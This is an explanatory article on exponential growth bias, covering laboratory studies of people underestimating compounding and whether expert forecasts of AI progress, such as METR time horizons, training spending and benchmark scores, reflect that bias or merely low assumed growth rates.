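# Exponential growth bias in expert judgments of AI progress

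## Exponential growth, doubling times and the habit of projecting straight lines

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to neglect compounding and so underestimate quantities that grow by a constant factor per period. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with questions about pollution, savings and epidemics. It is relevant to forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) because some measures of AI progress have grown by a roughly constant factor per year, and research groups now ask experts to predict those measures one or more years ahead.

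Suppose the best AI system today has a time horizon of 5 hours, meaning that it succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a human expert 5 hours. Suppose also that the time horizon doubles every 4 months. After a year, it will have doubled three times, from 5 hours to 10, then 20, then 40. Someone who projects a straight line from the first four months, when the time horizon grew by 5 hours, would add 5 hours for each of the next two four-month periods and predict 20 hours, half the correct figure. Over two years, they would predict 35 hours, although six doublings would bring the time horizon to 320.

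### Levels, growth rates and doublings

The level of a quantity is its value at a given date, such as a time horizon of 5 hours today or 40 hours in a year. The growth rate is the proportional change per unit of time, in this case about 19% a month. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double, and it stays constant only if growth is exponential. If the time horizon went from 5 to 10 hours in four months and then took eight more to reach 20, growth would have slowed, and no single doubling time would describe the whole year.

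With a constant doubling time, the level at any later date follows from

L(t) = L0 × 2^(t/T)

where L0 is the level at the start, t the time elapsed and T the doubling time, in the same unit as t. The exponent t/T is simply the number of doublings that fit into the elapsed time. In the running example it is 12/4 = 3, and 5 × 2³ = 40. Solving the same equation for T gives

T = t / log2(L(t)/L0)

which is useful when an expert has stated two levels and no rate. An expert who expects 5 hours to become 20 in a year expects a fourfold increase, or two doublings, so the implied doubling time is 6 months. This is also what the straight-line answer to the running example amounts to: read as a forecast of exponential growth, 20 hours is the answer of someone who expects a doubling every 6 months.

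The logarithm in that formula, log2 of the ratio of two levels, counts doublings, which are the natural unit for the gap between two answers. Answers of 20 and 40 hours are one doubling apart, and so are answers of 160 and 320 hours, although the second gap is eight times as large in hours. Measuring gaps in hours therefore exaggerates long-range disagreements relative to short-range ones.

The time needed to reach a threshold is the doubling time, T, multiplied by the number of doublings between the present level and the threshold. A time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time human work, is five doublings above 5 hours, so at one doubling every 4 months it would take 20 months to reach. Adding 5 hours every 4 months, as a straight-line projection does, would take 124 months, or more than ten years. Underestimating a future level and predicting too late a date can therefore both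 come from projecting a straight line.

A growth rate and a doubling time express the same information, since a quantity that doubles every T months grows by 2^(1/T) − 1 each month. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) used this equivalence to describe the same imaginary epidemic in two ways to two groups of Swiss university students. One group read that cases grew by 26% a day, and the other that cases doubled every 3 days. The two descriptions differ only by rounding. In both, the 974 initial cases become about a million after 30 days, because ten doublings multiply the starting number by 1,024.

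The table converts some doubling times that come up often in discussions of AI.

| Doubling time | Growth per month | Growth per year | 5 hours becomes, after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6% | 2x | 10 hours |
| 7 months | 10% | 3.3x | 16 hours |
| 6 months | 12% | 4x | 20 hours |
| 4 months | 19% | 8x | 40 hours |
| 3.6 months | 21% | about 10x | 50 hours |
| 3 months | 26% | 16x | 80 hours |

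A seemingly modest change in doubling time, from 7 months to 4, multiplies the one-year projection by about 2.4 and the two-year projection by about 6. Published estimates of AI progress differ by about this much. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), from METR, a research group that tests AI systems, gives a doubling time of about 7 months for 2019 to 2025, while the title of a later commentary, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, states the faster recent pace.

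### How people project growth

As far as Levy and Tasoff could establish in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, the first published experiment on the bias was by William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria in 1975. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) describes the experiment. Participants saw an index of air pollution for 1970 to 1974, which read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. Some had to predict, by intuition, where the index would stand in 1979. Others had to say when it would reach 25,000 if nobody acted to stop it.

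Each number in the series is roughly 2.7 times the one before. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, later printed the same five numbers and gave 22,026 as the best prediction for five years after the last one. Few people would guess a number that large from a list that ends at 148. Adding the last yearly increase, 93, five more times gives 613, which is about five doublings too low.

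In some conditions of the 1975 experiment, 90% of participants answered below half the correct value, or more than one doubling short, and two-thirds answered below a tenth of it, or more than 3.3 doublings short. Critics have since found flaws in the design, but other researchers have found the same underestimation with different materials.

Only some people who answer too low are projecting a straight line. According to Teichman and Zamir, Fabian Christandl and Detlef Fetchenhauer asked participants in a later experiment to describe their thinking, and about a third had multiplied the growth rate by the number of periods, as if growth were linear. Others did the same and then added something for compounding, often too little, and others guessed. Levy and Tasoff, using people's valuations of financial assets, also estimated that about a third of a representative US sample ignored compounding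 altogether.

The average of a group's guesses, though, can look very much like a straight line. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked people to guess the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The average guesses rose almost linearly. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, as one would expect from a straight line drawn across a curve that bends upward. Over a short period, then, people can guess too high or too low, but they consistently underestimate growth when they project forward from a value they know, as AI forecasters do.

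People who ignore compounding also underestimate growth more when the rate is given for a shorter period, because there are more periods over which growth compounds. For example, a 5-hour time horizon that doubles every 4 months reaches 40 hours after a year. A person who is told the doubling time but adds 5 hours every 4 months answers 20 hours. If the same person is instead told that the horizon grows by 19% a month, which is about the same rate, they multiply 19% by 12, get 228%, and answer 16.4 hours.

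### Asking experts about AI progress

Elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining quantitative judgments from experts, including their uncertainty. The organisers define the quantity exactly, usually state its present value, and ask each expert for a best guess and a range or set of probabilities. These answers can be scored afterwards, unlike an opinion such as "progress will be fast", which is compatible with almost any number.

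The organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys, give more or less that reason for their project. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they complain that earlier surveys rarely fully quantified the opinions they collected, which makes those opinions hard to evaluate or use for policy. The panel includes computer scientists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Such a panel is useful even where trends have been measured, because somebody still has to judge whether past trends will continue.

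Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI system is predicted to succeed with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group first estimates how long skilled people take to complete each task in a collection, mainly of software work. It then fits a curve to the AI system's successes and failures against human task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. Because success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, the 80% time horizon is always shorter than the 50% one. Both figures refer to human working time, not to how long an AI system can work on its own. A system with a time horizon of 5 hours may finish a task that takes a human expert 5 hours in a fraction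 of that time.

### Slow growth, or fast growth left uncompounded

In the pollution experiment, the researchers supplied the growth figures, so there was a correct answer and a lower one was an error. Experts forecasting AI progress have to estimate the growth rate themselves before projecting it, so a low forecast can come from a low estimate of the rate or from a mistake in the projection.

In the running example, suppose an expert predicts that the time horizon will be about 16 hours after a year. The expert may believe that it doubles every 7 months, which correctly compounds to 5 × 2^(12/7), or 16.4 hours. But an expert who accepts the 4-month doubling time, thinks of it as 19% a month and forgets to compound also predicts 16.4 hours, as calculated above. Nobody can tell these two experts apart from this prediction alone, even though the yearly growth factors implied by their doubling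 times differ by a factor of more than two.

A low forecast can come from a belief that growth is slow or from a failure to compound, and the two call for different responses. An expert who believes in slow growth has made no arithmetic mistake but may still be wrong about AI, which can be checked by discussing the evidence on the growth rate. The expert may have good reasons for the belief. Teichman and Zamir point out that exponential growth in a closed system eventually stops or bends into an S-shape, and the expert may expect something similar for AI. An expert who failed to compound needs a calculator or a better question rather than new evidence about AI. An analyst who assumes that every low forecast is biased, and scales it up, will attribute to the slow-growth expert a view that the expert rejects, while one who assumes that no low forecast is biased will mistake arithmetic errors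 for expert opinion.

Sometimes a forecaster shows enough working for readers to tell whether a low forecast came from a compounding error or a low assumed growth rate. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of that year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the starting level was about 5 hours and that time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours because the recent pace might have been faster, and gave 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Over roughly a year, reaching 15, 24 or 40 hours implies doubling times of about 7.6, 5.3 and 4 months respectively. By early March a new model had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a very wide margin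 of error, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. The forecast compounded growth correctly, since two doublings of 5 hours make 20, but it looked low because the assumed rate was low.

Most survey answers come without such working. In April and May 2026 the LEAP organisers asked their panel for the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an expert median of 3.4 hours. The longest horizon when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours, so the median implies 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one about every 7 months. An expert who gave the median answer may have believed in that doubling time. An expert who believed in a doubling every 5 months, or growth of 15% a month, would also have answered 3.4 hours if they added up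 the monthly growth without compounding it. With compounding, they would have answered 4.8 hours.

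## How large the bias is and whether expertise removes it

An expert who believes in a doubling every 5 months and answers 3.4 hours instead of 4.8 underestimates by half a doubling. Psychologists have recorded far larger errors, of about seven doublings when participants had to project a price 13 years ahead. But most participants were students or members of the public, and they often had to answer by intuition, without a calculator. AI experts see exponential trends in their work and can use a spreadsheet, so the laboratory figures may be a poor guide to the size of the experts' errors.

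### The 1975 experiments and the "correct" answer

Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue graphs as well as number series like the pollution index. Two years later, Timmers and Wagenaar used a similar procedure with falling series. They gave 35 students at Utrecht a booklet of 21 series, allowed 30 seconds for each, and told them to estimate intuitively and not to apply formal mathematical rules.

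People who work this way account for only a small part of the growth. In the 1975 study, most participants extrapolated as if the exponent were about a fifth of its true size when they saw numbers, and about a twenty-fifth when they saw a graph. For the pollution index, using a fifth of the exponent means allowing for one year's growth instead of five, which gives a prediction of about 400 instead of 22,026.

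Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, repeats an objection from 1979 that no continuation of a series is correct unless the experimenter states the rule that generated it. Wagenaar's participants had only the numbers, so by this argument 22,026 is not the one correct answer. A fourth-degree polynomial passes exactly through all five pollution figures and reaches 4,353 five years later, about a fifth of the exponential answer. A participant who continued the series that way would have broken no instruction but would still have scored below half the "correct" value, as 90% of participants did in some conditions.

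The objection doesn't apply to experiments in which the researchers state the rule. Jones describes one that Keren published in 1983. Canadian participants read that an item had cost $0.61, $1.04, $1.76 and $3.00 in the last four years, and that inflation had been 70% a year. They had to predict the price after another 13 years at the same rate. The answer is 3 × 1.7^13, or $2,971. The median participant said $20.70. The correct price is almost ten doublings of $3.00, while the median answer is fewer than three.

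Jones thinks people continue a rising series as if it were quadratic, a curve that bends upward far less than an exponential. The best-fitting quadratic gives $55.40 for Keren's question, much nearer the median answer than $2,971 is. A straight line comes nearer still, since adding the last yearly increase, $1.24, another 13 times gives $19.12.

Straight-line projection cannot explain every result, though. A straight line through a falling exponential series soon drops below zero, so people who projected one would overestimate the decline, but the Utrecht students underestimated it. They were also much more accurate than earlier participants had been with rising series. The median student used between 54% and 65% of the exponent, and about a quarter answered correctly. Timmers and Wagenaar therefore suggested presenting some growing quantities as their inverses, such as land per person instead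 of population size.

### Three models of the error

Wagenaar and Sagaria's model, in the form that Keren used, describes a person's estimate of the level after a time t as

a × L0 × (1 + r)^(bt)

where L0 is the starting level and r the growth rate per unit of time. The factor b is at most 1, and a lower value means that the person uses less of the growth. The multiplier a allows for people who sense that their answer is too low and raise it. Keren's participants answered as if a were 1.9 and b were 0.19, or in other words as if the price had started at $5.73 and inflation had lasted less than two and a half years. The economists Stango and Zinman, who brought the bias into economics in 2009, take the case in which a is 1, so that b alone measures the error.

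Levy and Tasoff instead treat the person as someone who compounds part of the growth and adds up the rest. With a constant growth rate r over n periods, the estimate is

L0 × [(1 + cr)^n + (1 − c)rn]

where c measures accuracy (they write it as α). At c = 1 the person compounds correctly, and at c = 0 the formula gives a straight line. The median estimate in their US sample was 0.6.

The table applies these models to a time horizon of 5 hours that doubles every 4 months.

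| How the person projects | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Compounds correctly | 40 hours | 320 hours |
| Uses half the exponent (a = 1, b = 0.5) | 14 hours | 40 hours |
| Adds 19% of the starting level every month (c = 0) | 16 hours | 28 hours |
| Adds 100% of the starting level every 4 months (c = 0) | 20 hours | 35 hours |
| Adds 700% of the starting level every year (c = 0) | 40 hours | 75 hours |
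| Compounds partly, by the month (c = 0.6) | 23 hours | 75 hours |
| Compounds partly, by the doubling (c = 0.6) | 26 hours | 96 hours |

The three rows with c = 0 differ only in the unit of time, yet their answers for the first year range from 16 hours to the correct 40. A person who hears that the time horizon grows eightfold a year has nothing to compound until the second year, so their first-year answer is correct. A person who hears a daily or hourly rate and multiplies it by the number of days or hours in the year will answer about 15.4 hours, because the summed growth approaches the natural logarithm of 8, which is 2.08. Researchers who report a group's bias should therefore also report the unit of time they used to state the growth.

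In Wagenaar and Sagaria's model, halving the exponent halves the number of doublings, whether the person thinks in months or in years. The model also implies that people go wrong from the first period. With b at 0.5, a quantity that doubles in one period appears to grow by only 41%. Some of Levy and Tasoff's questions involved a single period, and three-quarters of their participants answered those exactly right. This favours Levy and Tasoff's own model, at least when people know the growth rate.

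People who have to estimate a growth rate from a series of numbers may make a different mistake. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), concluded that participants underestimated the growth factor and then applied it consistently. If so, a person with b at 0.5 makes the same forecast as an expert who believes that the time horizon doubles every 8 months. Jones found this account implausible for Keren's experiment, where participants already had the correct rate and had no reason to replace it. But AI experts, like Wagenaar and Timmers's participants, often have to estimate the growth rate before they can compound it. They work from the scores of successive models, perhaps on a graph.

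The models also differ in how the implied doubling time changes as the projection gets longer. For someone who uses half the exponent, it is 8 months at both one year and two. For someone who adds 19% of the starting level every month, it is 7 months over the first year and almost 10 over both years. Asking for projections at two dates can therefore tell these errors apart, although an expert who expects growth to slow will also give answers with a lengthening doubling time.

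### Knowledge, calculators and confidence

Levy and Tasoff asked participants ten questions about the value of financial assets and paid them for accuracy. Because the survey was online, participants could use a calculator or ask a friend. Even so, 96% of them underestimated compound growth to some degree. Neither age nor education was related to accuracy, and a graph intended to correct the bias had no effect.

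In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) tested 76 second-year business students whose training should have helped them. Their German university teaches compound interest extensively in the first year, and they averaged 9.3 out of 10 on a numeracy test and 3.9 out of 4 on a financial literacy test. The students answered 14 questions about savings and investments with pen and paper, then again with a pocket calculator. The researchers attributed the part of each student's error that the calculator removed to arithmetic, and the rest to conceptual problems, such as not knowing which formula to use.

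Without the calculator, the students came within 10% of the correct answer only 8% of the time. When they had to project a value forward, the median answer was 54% too low, an error of a little more than one doubling. When they had to work backward from a future value to a present one, the median answer was 41% too high.

The calculator helped enormously with some questions and hardly at all with others:

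| Type of question | Within 10%, no calculator | Within 10%, with calculator |
|---|---|---|
| One growing amount | 11% | 89% |
| Sum or difference of two growing amounts | 5% | 87% |
| Two growth processes multiplied together | 8% | 78% |
| Sum of several amounts growing for different lengths of time | 2% | 10% |

Projecting a time horizon from a known doubling time is a question of the simplest type, and an expert who does the calculation should get it right. Estimating all the training compute that a company will use over the next five years is a question of the hardest type, because the expert must add up amounts that have grown for different lengths of time. A calculator helps little if the expert does not see how to set up the sum.

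The students overestimated their accuracy. After each answer, they estimated the probability that it was within 10% of the correct one. Without the calculator, their average estimate was 37%, more than four times the actual share. With the calculator, they judged their accuracy well on the simple questions, but on the hardest type their average estimate was 59% and only 10% of their answers were that close.

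The students were no better at judging when they needed help. Cordes and colleagues asked them how much of their possible winnings, up to 15 euros, they would pay to use the calculator on each question. They offered an average of 8.65 euros for the hardest questions, although the calculator increased winnings on those by only 1.62 euros. For the simplest questions they offered an average of 8.27 euros, almost exactly what the calculator added to their winnings. The students seem to have offered more when they felt unsure, whether or not arithmetic was the problem.

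Experts' confidence is a poor guide to whose projections need checking. Lammers and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the people who applied linear thinking most consistently were particularly confident in their wrong forecasts.

A calculator helped the German students a great deal, yet the Americans did badly even though they were free to use one. The students had learned the formula, and the experimenters gave them a calculator and asked the question again, whereas many of the Americans may not have known the formula or thought they needed it. An expert who fills in a survey quickly could make the same mistake as the students did before they received the calculator, despite knowing how to compound.

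Said and Fischer (2021) argue in *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning* that people often understand a relationship better than their extrapolations suggest, so someone who extrapolates badly may still know the rule.

### Warnings and smaller steps

Knowing about the bias does not remove it. Most of the Swiss students in Schonger and Sele's epidemic experiment underestimated fast growth, even though they were highly educated and knew about exponential growth bias. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) reports the same result for 122 people during the coronavirus pandemic, when exponential growth was constantly in the news.

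A warning just before the question may help more. In their first coronavirus study, Lammers and colleagues found that people underestimated the growth in cases over the previous five days by 46% on average. In a second study, they gave half of the participants a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine cases rising at a constant pace, and that cases in the United States were doubling every three days. The warned group's guesses curved upward more, but the warning removed only part of the bias. The other group was not told the doubling time, so the improvement may have come from that figure rather than from the warning about the bias.

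A third study avoided this problem. All participants read the current number of infections and the three-day doubling time, then predicted the number of cases 15 days later. One group answered directly. The other first predicted the number at four intermediate dates, three days apart. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher, a difference of almost one and a half doublings. Both groups had the same information, so the extra steps must have caused the difference.

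The steps in that study were exactly one doubling time long, so participants only had to double the previous number. Levy and Tasoff's results suggest that this works because most people make no mistake over a single period. In the running example, an organiser could ask for the time horizon after 4, 8 and 12 months. An expert who accepts the 4-month doubling time would probably write 10, 20 and 40 hours. One-month steps would help less, because few people can compound 19% growth twelve times in their heads.

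Other attempts to correct the bias have a mixed record. Wagenaar and Timmers found in 1978 that people extrapolate no better when they see more data points. Lammers and colleagues note that most earlier researchers found the bias hard to overcome. They suggest that their own participants were more receptive because the coronavirus threatened them personally and was in the news every day. AI experts also have an interest in their subject, but a short warning may not work as well on them.

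Forecasters can also misremember past levels. Participants in the first coronavirus study remembered a flatter curve than the real one. Suppose an expert knows that the time horizon is now 5 hours but believes it was 1 hour a year ago, when it was about 38 minutes. The expert will calculate a doubling time of 5.2 months instead of 4, and compounding carefully from there will not correct the error. Showing experts the past data prevents this mistake, even if it doesn't improve their extrapolation.

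### When a low projection is reasonable

Trend damping means predicting that a trend will flatten more than its past course suggests. Forecasters do it with falling sales as well as rising ones, so it is not specific to exponential growth. Harvey and Reimers argued in 2013 that the habit may suit a world in which most growth slows down.

Expecting growth to slow (damping) can produce the same numbers as failing to compound. A straight-line forecast that starts at 5 hours and rises by 5 hours every 4 months reaches 10 hours after 4 months, 20 after 12 and 40 after 28, so successive doublings take 4, 8 and 16 months. An expert who compounds correctly but believes that progress will slow in this way should answer 20 hours for the end of the first year.

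This explanation fits the pollution experiment fairly well. Pollution that rises 150-fold in five years is hard to imagine, and participants might reasonably have expected something to interrupt it. It may also explain part of the coronavirus results, because people were guessing about a real epidemic and already had opinions about it. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, and it seems unlikely that they were simply worse at arithmetic. Lammers and colleagues link the difference to President Trump's statements playing down the virus.

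Damping is a less convincing explanation when the experimenter fixes the growth rate. Keren told participants to assume the same inflation for another 13 years. Some may still have rejected an answer near $3,000 because it looked absurd. This idea gets some support from Israel, where Keren repeated the experiment after years of high inflation. Jones notes that the Israeli participants gave higher answers, although they were still too low. But rejecting the correct answer because it looks too large is still an error, since the question ruled out a slowdown.

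The calculator experiment is the best evidence that people fail to compound even when they have no reason to expect slower growth. The German students answered questions about savings and investments that gave the growth rate. Having a calculator raised the share of accurate answers on the simplest questions from 11% to 89%, which would not have happened if the students had answered too low because they expected growth to slow.

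### Evidence on experts

The evidence on experts is thin. Lammers and colleagues state that the bias appears even in people with mathematical training or relevant experience of growth. They cite Levy and Tasoff's survey, the 1975 experiments, and a 2009 study in which Christandl and Fetchenhauer compared how laypeople and experts judge the effect of economic growth. According to Timmers and Wagenaar, experience in the 1975 experiments mainly increased the multiplier a and left b much the same. Experienced participants seem to have known that the answer should be large without becoming more sensitive to how fast a particular series was growing.

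If AI experts are like them, they will give higher answers than laypeople, but their answers will differ too little between a doubling time of 7 months and one of 4 months. Some may overshoot when growth is slow, if they have learned to expect big numbers. This is speculation based on a few experiments on other subjects, but an organiser could test it by asking the same experts to project several growth rates.

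Two 2021 studies also compared experts' real forecasts with what happened later, and in both the experts mostly predicted too little change. Meng and colleagues found that energy experts expected the costs of energy technologies to fall less than they did. Recchia and colleagues found that British experts expected the coronavirus pandemic in the United Kingdom to be smaller than it was.

These results are closer to AI forecasting than a question about savings is, because the experts were judging uncertain developments in their own fields. That uncertainty also makes the results weak evidence about whether the experts compounded correctly. An energy expert may have underestimated how much governments would support a technology, and an epidemiologist may have expected restrictions to work better or last longer than they did. Either could have compounded a reasonable growth rate correctly and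 still been wrong. To separate errors in compounding from errors in the assumed growth rate, the researchers would have had to ask each expert for a growth rate as well as a final figure, or supply the rate themselves.

None of these studies asked AI researchers to project a given growth rate. The closest comparison is with the German business students, who had learned the formula, overrated their intuition and answered simple questions correctly once they used a calculator. AI researchers probably have more mathematical training than those students, and they work with logarithmic charts and doubling times. Few of them would probably fail to work out that three doublings turn 5 hours into 40 if they did the calculation. It is unknown how many of them do calculate when they answer a survey.

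## Whether AI forecasts show the same error

Many published AI forecasts can now be compared with outcomes, which provides a rough test of whether experts neglect compounding. Experts who project AI progress in straight lines should underestimate growing quantities, and by more doublings the further ahead they look. Several prominent forecasts were too low, but where the forecasters explained their reasoning, most had compounded correctly from a growth rate that turned out to be too low.

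### Training spending in the 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs LEAP, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about threats to humanity, including AI. One question was how much the computing for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. About a third of the experts who answered this question or a related one on training efficiency worked neither on AI nor on catastrophic risk in general.

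The forecasters gave amounts in dollars rather than growth rates. Hadshar, in an analysis written with the institute, inferred the rates afterwards. Each forecaster had given a 5th and a 95th percentile for each date. The lower percentiles for 2024 and 2050 imply one constant yearly growth rate, and the upper percentiles imply another:

g = (L(2050)/L(2024))^(1/26) − 1

Hadshar compared the resulting ranges with the range that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, used in a 2023 model of when AI would transform the economy.

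| | Yearly growth in spending | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 6.4% to 11% | 11.2 to 6.6 years |
| XPT experts | 5.7% to 19.5% | 12.5 to 3.9 years |
| Epoch AI | 34% to 91.4% | 2.4 to 1.1 years |

The model's median year for the arrival of transformative AI was 2036 with Epoch's own figures, 2052 with those of the tournament's experts, and 2065 with those of its superforecasters. Spending growth accounted for more of the difference than any other input.

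Straight-line projection could produce a gap of this size. A forecaster who accepted Epoch's lower rate of 34% but added 34% of the starting amount every year would predict spending 9.8 times as high after 26 years, whereas compounding gives about 2,000 times. A 9.8-fold increase is equivalent to compound growth of 9.2% a year, which lies inside both of the tournament's ranges. The same mistake with Epoch's upper rate gives 13.1%, which is inside the experts' range and a little above the superforecasters'.

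However, the forecasters had good reason to reject Epoch's rates over such a long period. Epoch extrapolated past trends, and its staff did not present the result as their overall view. If spending started at $60 million and grew by 91.4% a year for 26 years, a single training run would cost about $1,300 trillion, roughly ten times what the world economy now produces in a year. Spending growth has to slow well before that, and a forecast that allows for the slowdown will have a lower average growth rate.

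The forecasters' written explanations, which Hadshar quotes, suggest that many of them reasoned this way. Some believed that the largest training runs had cost around $10 million for several years. Others expected a shortage of training data, tighter budgets at technology companies, or better algorithms that would make large runs unnecessary. One team knew about the exponential trend but thought it had already broken. They calculated that a run on that trend would have cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion in 2021, and pointed out that GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, had cost only $4.6 million.

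The explanations are even clearer for the question about efficiency, which asked how much less computation researchers would need to train an image classifier as good as AlexNet, a well-known neural network from 2012. Efficiency had improved 44-fold in the seven years to May 2019, doubling about every 16 months. One team compounded this trend correctly and got 382-fold by 2024 and 9,768-fold by 2030. A straight line would have given about 69-fold and 105-fold. Forecasters who gave lower forecasts argued that such fast improvement usually falls back towards the average, or that researchers had lost interest in this measure.

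The efficiency forecasts imply doubling times of 16 months to 2 years for the experts and 18 months to 3.3 years for the superforecasters, compared with Epoch's range of 5.6 to 17 months. The experts' fastest rate matches the trend available to them at the time. Epoch drew on research that was published after the tournament closed and covered language models as well as image classifiers. A forecaster who compounded the older trend correctly would still have predicted slower progress than most of Epoch's range implies.

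### How the tournament's AI forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probabilities the two groups had given to the actual results on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

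| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These are clear underestimates, but they are little evidence of how well forecasters judge compounding. A test score cannot keep doubling because it cannot rise above 100%, and an Olympiad medal is a single event. The four outcomes do not include spending or training efficiency.

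The same people were far too optimistic about some other technologies. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median domain expert 0.60 million. Those forecasts were five and almost six doublings too high, so they show no sign of a general habit of underestimating growth.

Underestimating compounding doesn't explain most of the superforecasters' scepticism about transformative AI either. Hadshar put their growth rates into Epoch's model, which does the compounding itself, and got a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. The superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly. If they projected spending in a straight line, correcting that would raise the model's figure and widen the gap. They must have doubted other parts of the model, such as the assumption that enough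 computation leads to transformative AI.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 is a better test, because time horizons had been growing exponentially and the reasoning is public. When Cotra published the forecast on Planned Obsolescence on 14 January, the longest measured 50% time horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

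In March, Cotra went back over the calculation and compared the rates that the forecast could have used.

| Source of the growth rate | Doubling time | 5 hours becomes, after a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trend for 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16.4 hours |
| Rule of thumb: two doublings a year | 6 months | 20 hours |
| METR's trend since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| Growth during 2025 alone | about 3.5 months | 54 hours |

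Cotra started from the rule of thumb because the pace of 2025 did not come to mind as readily. The starting date was also slightly wrong, since Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November, not at the beginning of January. Counting from November would have raised the first figure in the table from 16.4 to about 18.6 hours and the third from 43 to about 53, but the choice of doubling time mattered much more.

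In February Anthropic released Opus 4.6, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR first estimated its time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 12 after fixing an error in its statistical model. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.5 scored 5 hours and 20 minutes on the same updated set of tasks, so the improvement could have been anywhere from none to 3.6 doublings.

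Cotra therefore put less weight on the 12-hour estimate than on the individual tasks. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than 8 hours at least once, and four of them on every attempt. AI systems had also written a web browser and a compiler, work that would take people weeks or months. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. Going from 12 hours in February to 100 in December takes about three doublings, or one every 3.5 months. Cotra was thus using a higher starting level and, in effect, the pace of 2025.

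The latest measurements lie between the two forecasts. METR published an update on 20 November 2026 that used longer tasks than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was roughly 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the January median was 0.7 doublings too low and the March guess was at least 1.3 doublings too high, with a month of the year left.

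These gaps are approximate because time horizons are harder to estimate than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data and found that plausible errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

Cotra's January error was mainly in the rate, since the same calculation with either of the faster rates comes fairly close to the latest measurement. But Cotra may also have neglected compounding when allowing for uncertainty about the rate. Someone who takes a 118-day doubling time seriously should give substantial probability to 43 hours or more, yet Cotra's 80th percentile was 40. Cotra had not calculated the 43-hour figure at the time, and without it, raising the estimate from 20 hours to 24 can seem a reasonable allowance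 for a faster trend. Cotra later concluded that the median and especially the 80th percentile should have been higher.

### A survey of forecasts for 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the questions and the background figures that respondents saw. Most respondents had some experience in AI, but few had more than five years, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Such a group seems more likely to overestimate AI progress than to underestimate it.

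Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results. The first five rows of the table cover benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems.

| Question | Level at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
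| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at the current pace | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Revenue is the clearest case of exponential growth in the survey, and the median forecast was 0.9 doublings too low. Straight-line projection is unlikely to be the reason. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and applying a yearly growth factor to a single year involves no compounding. Tripling $4.7 billion gives $14.1 billion, and the median forecast was slightly above that.

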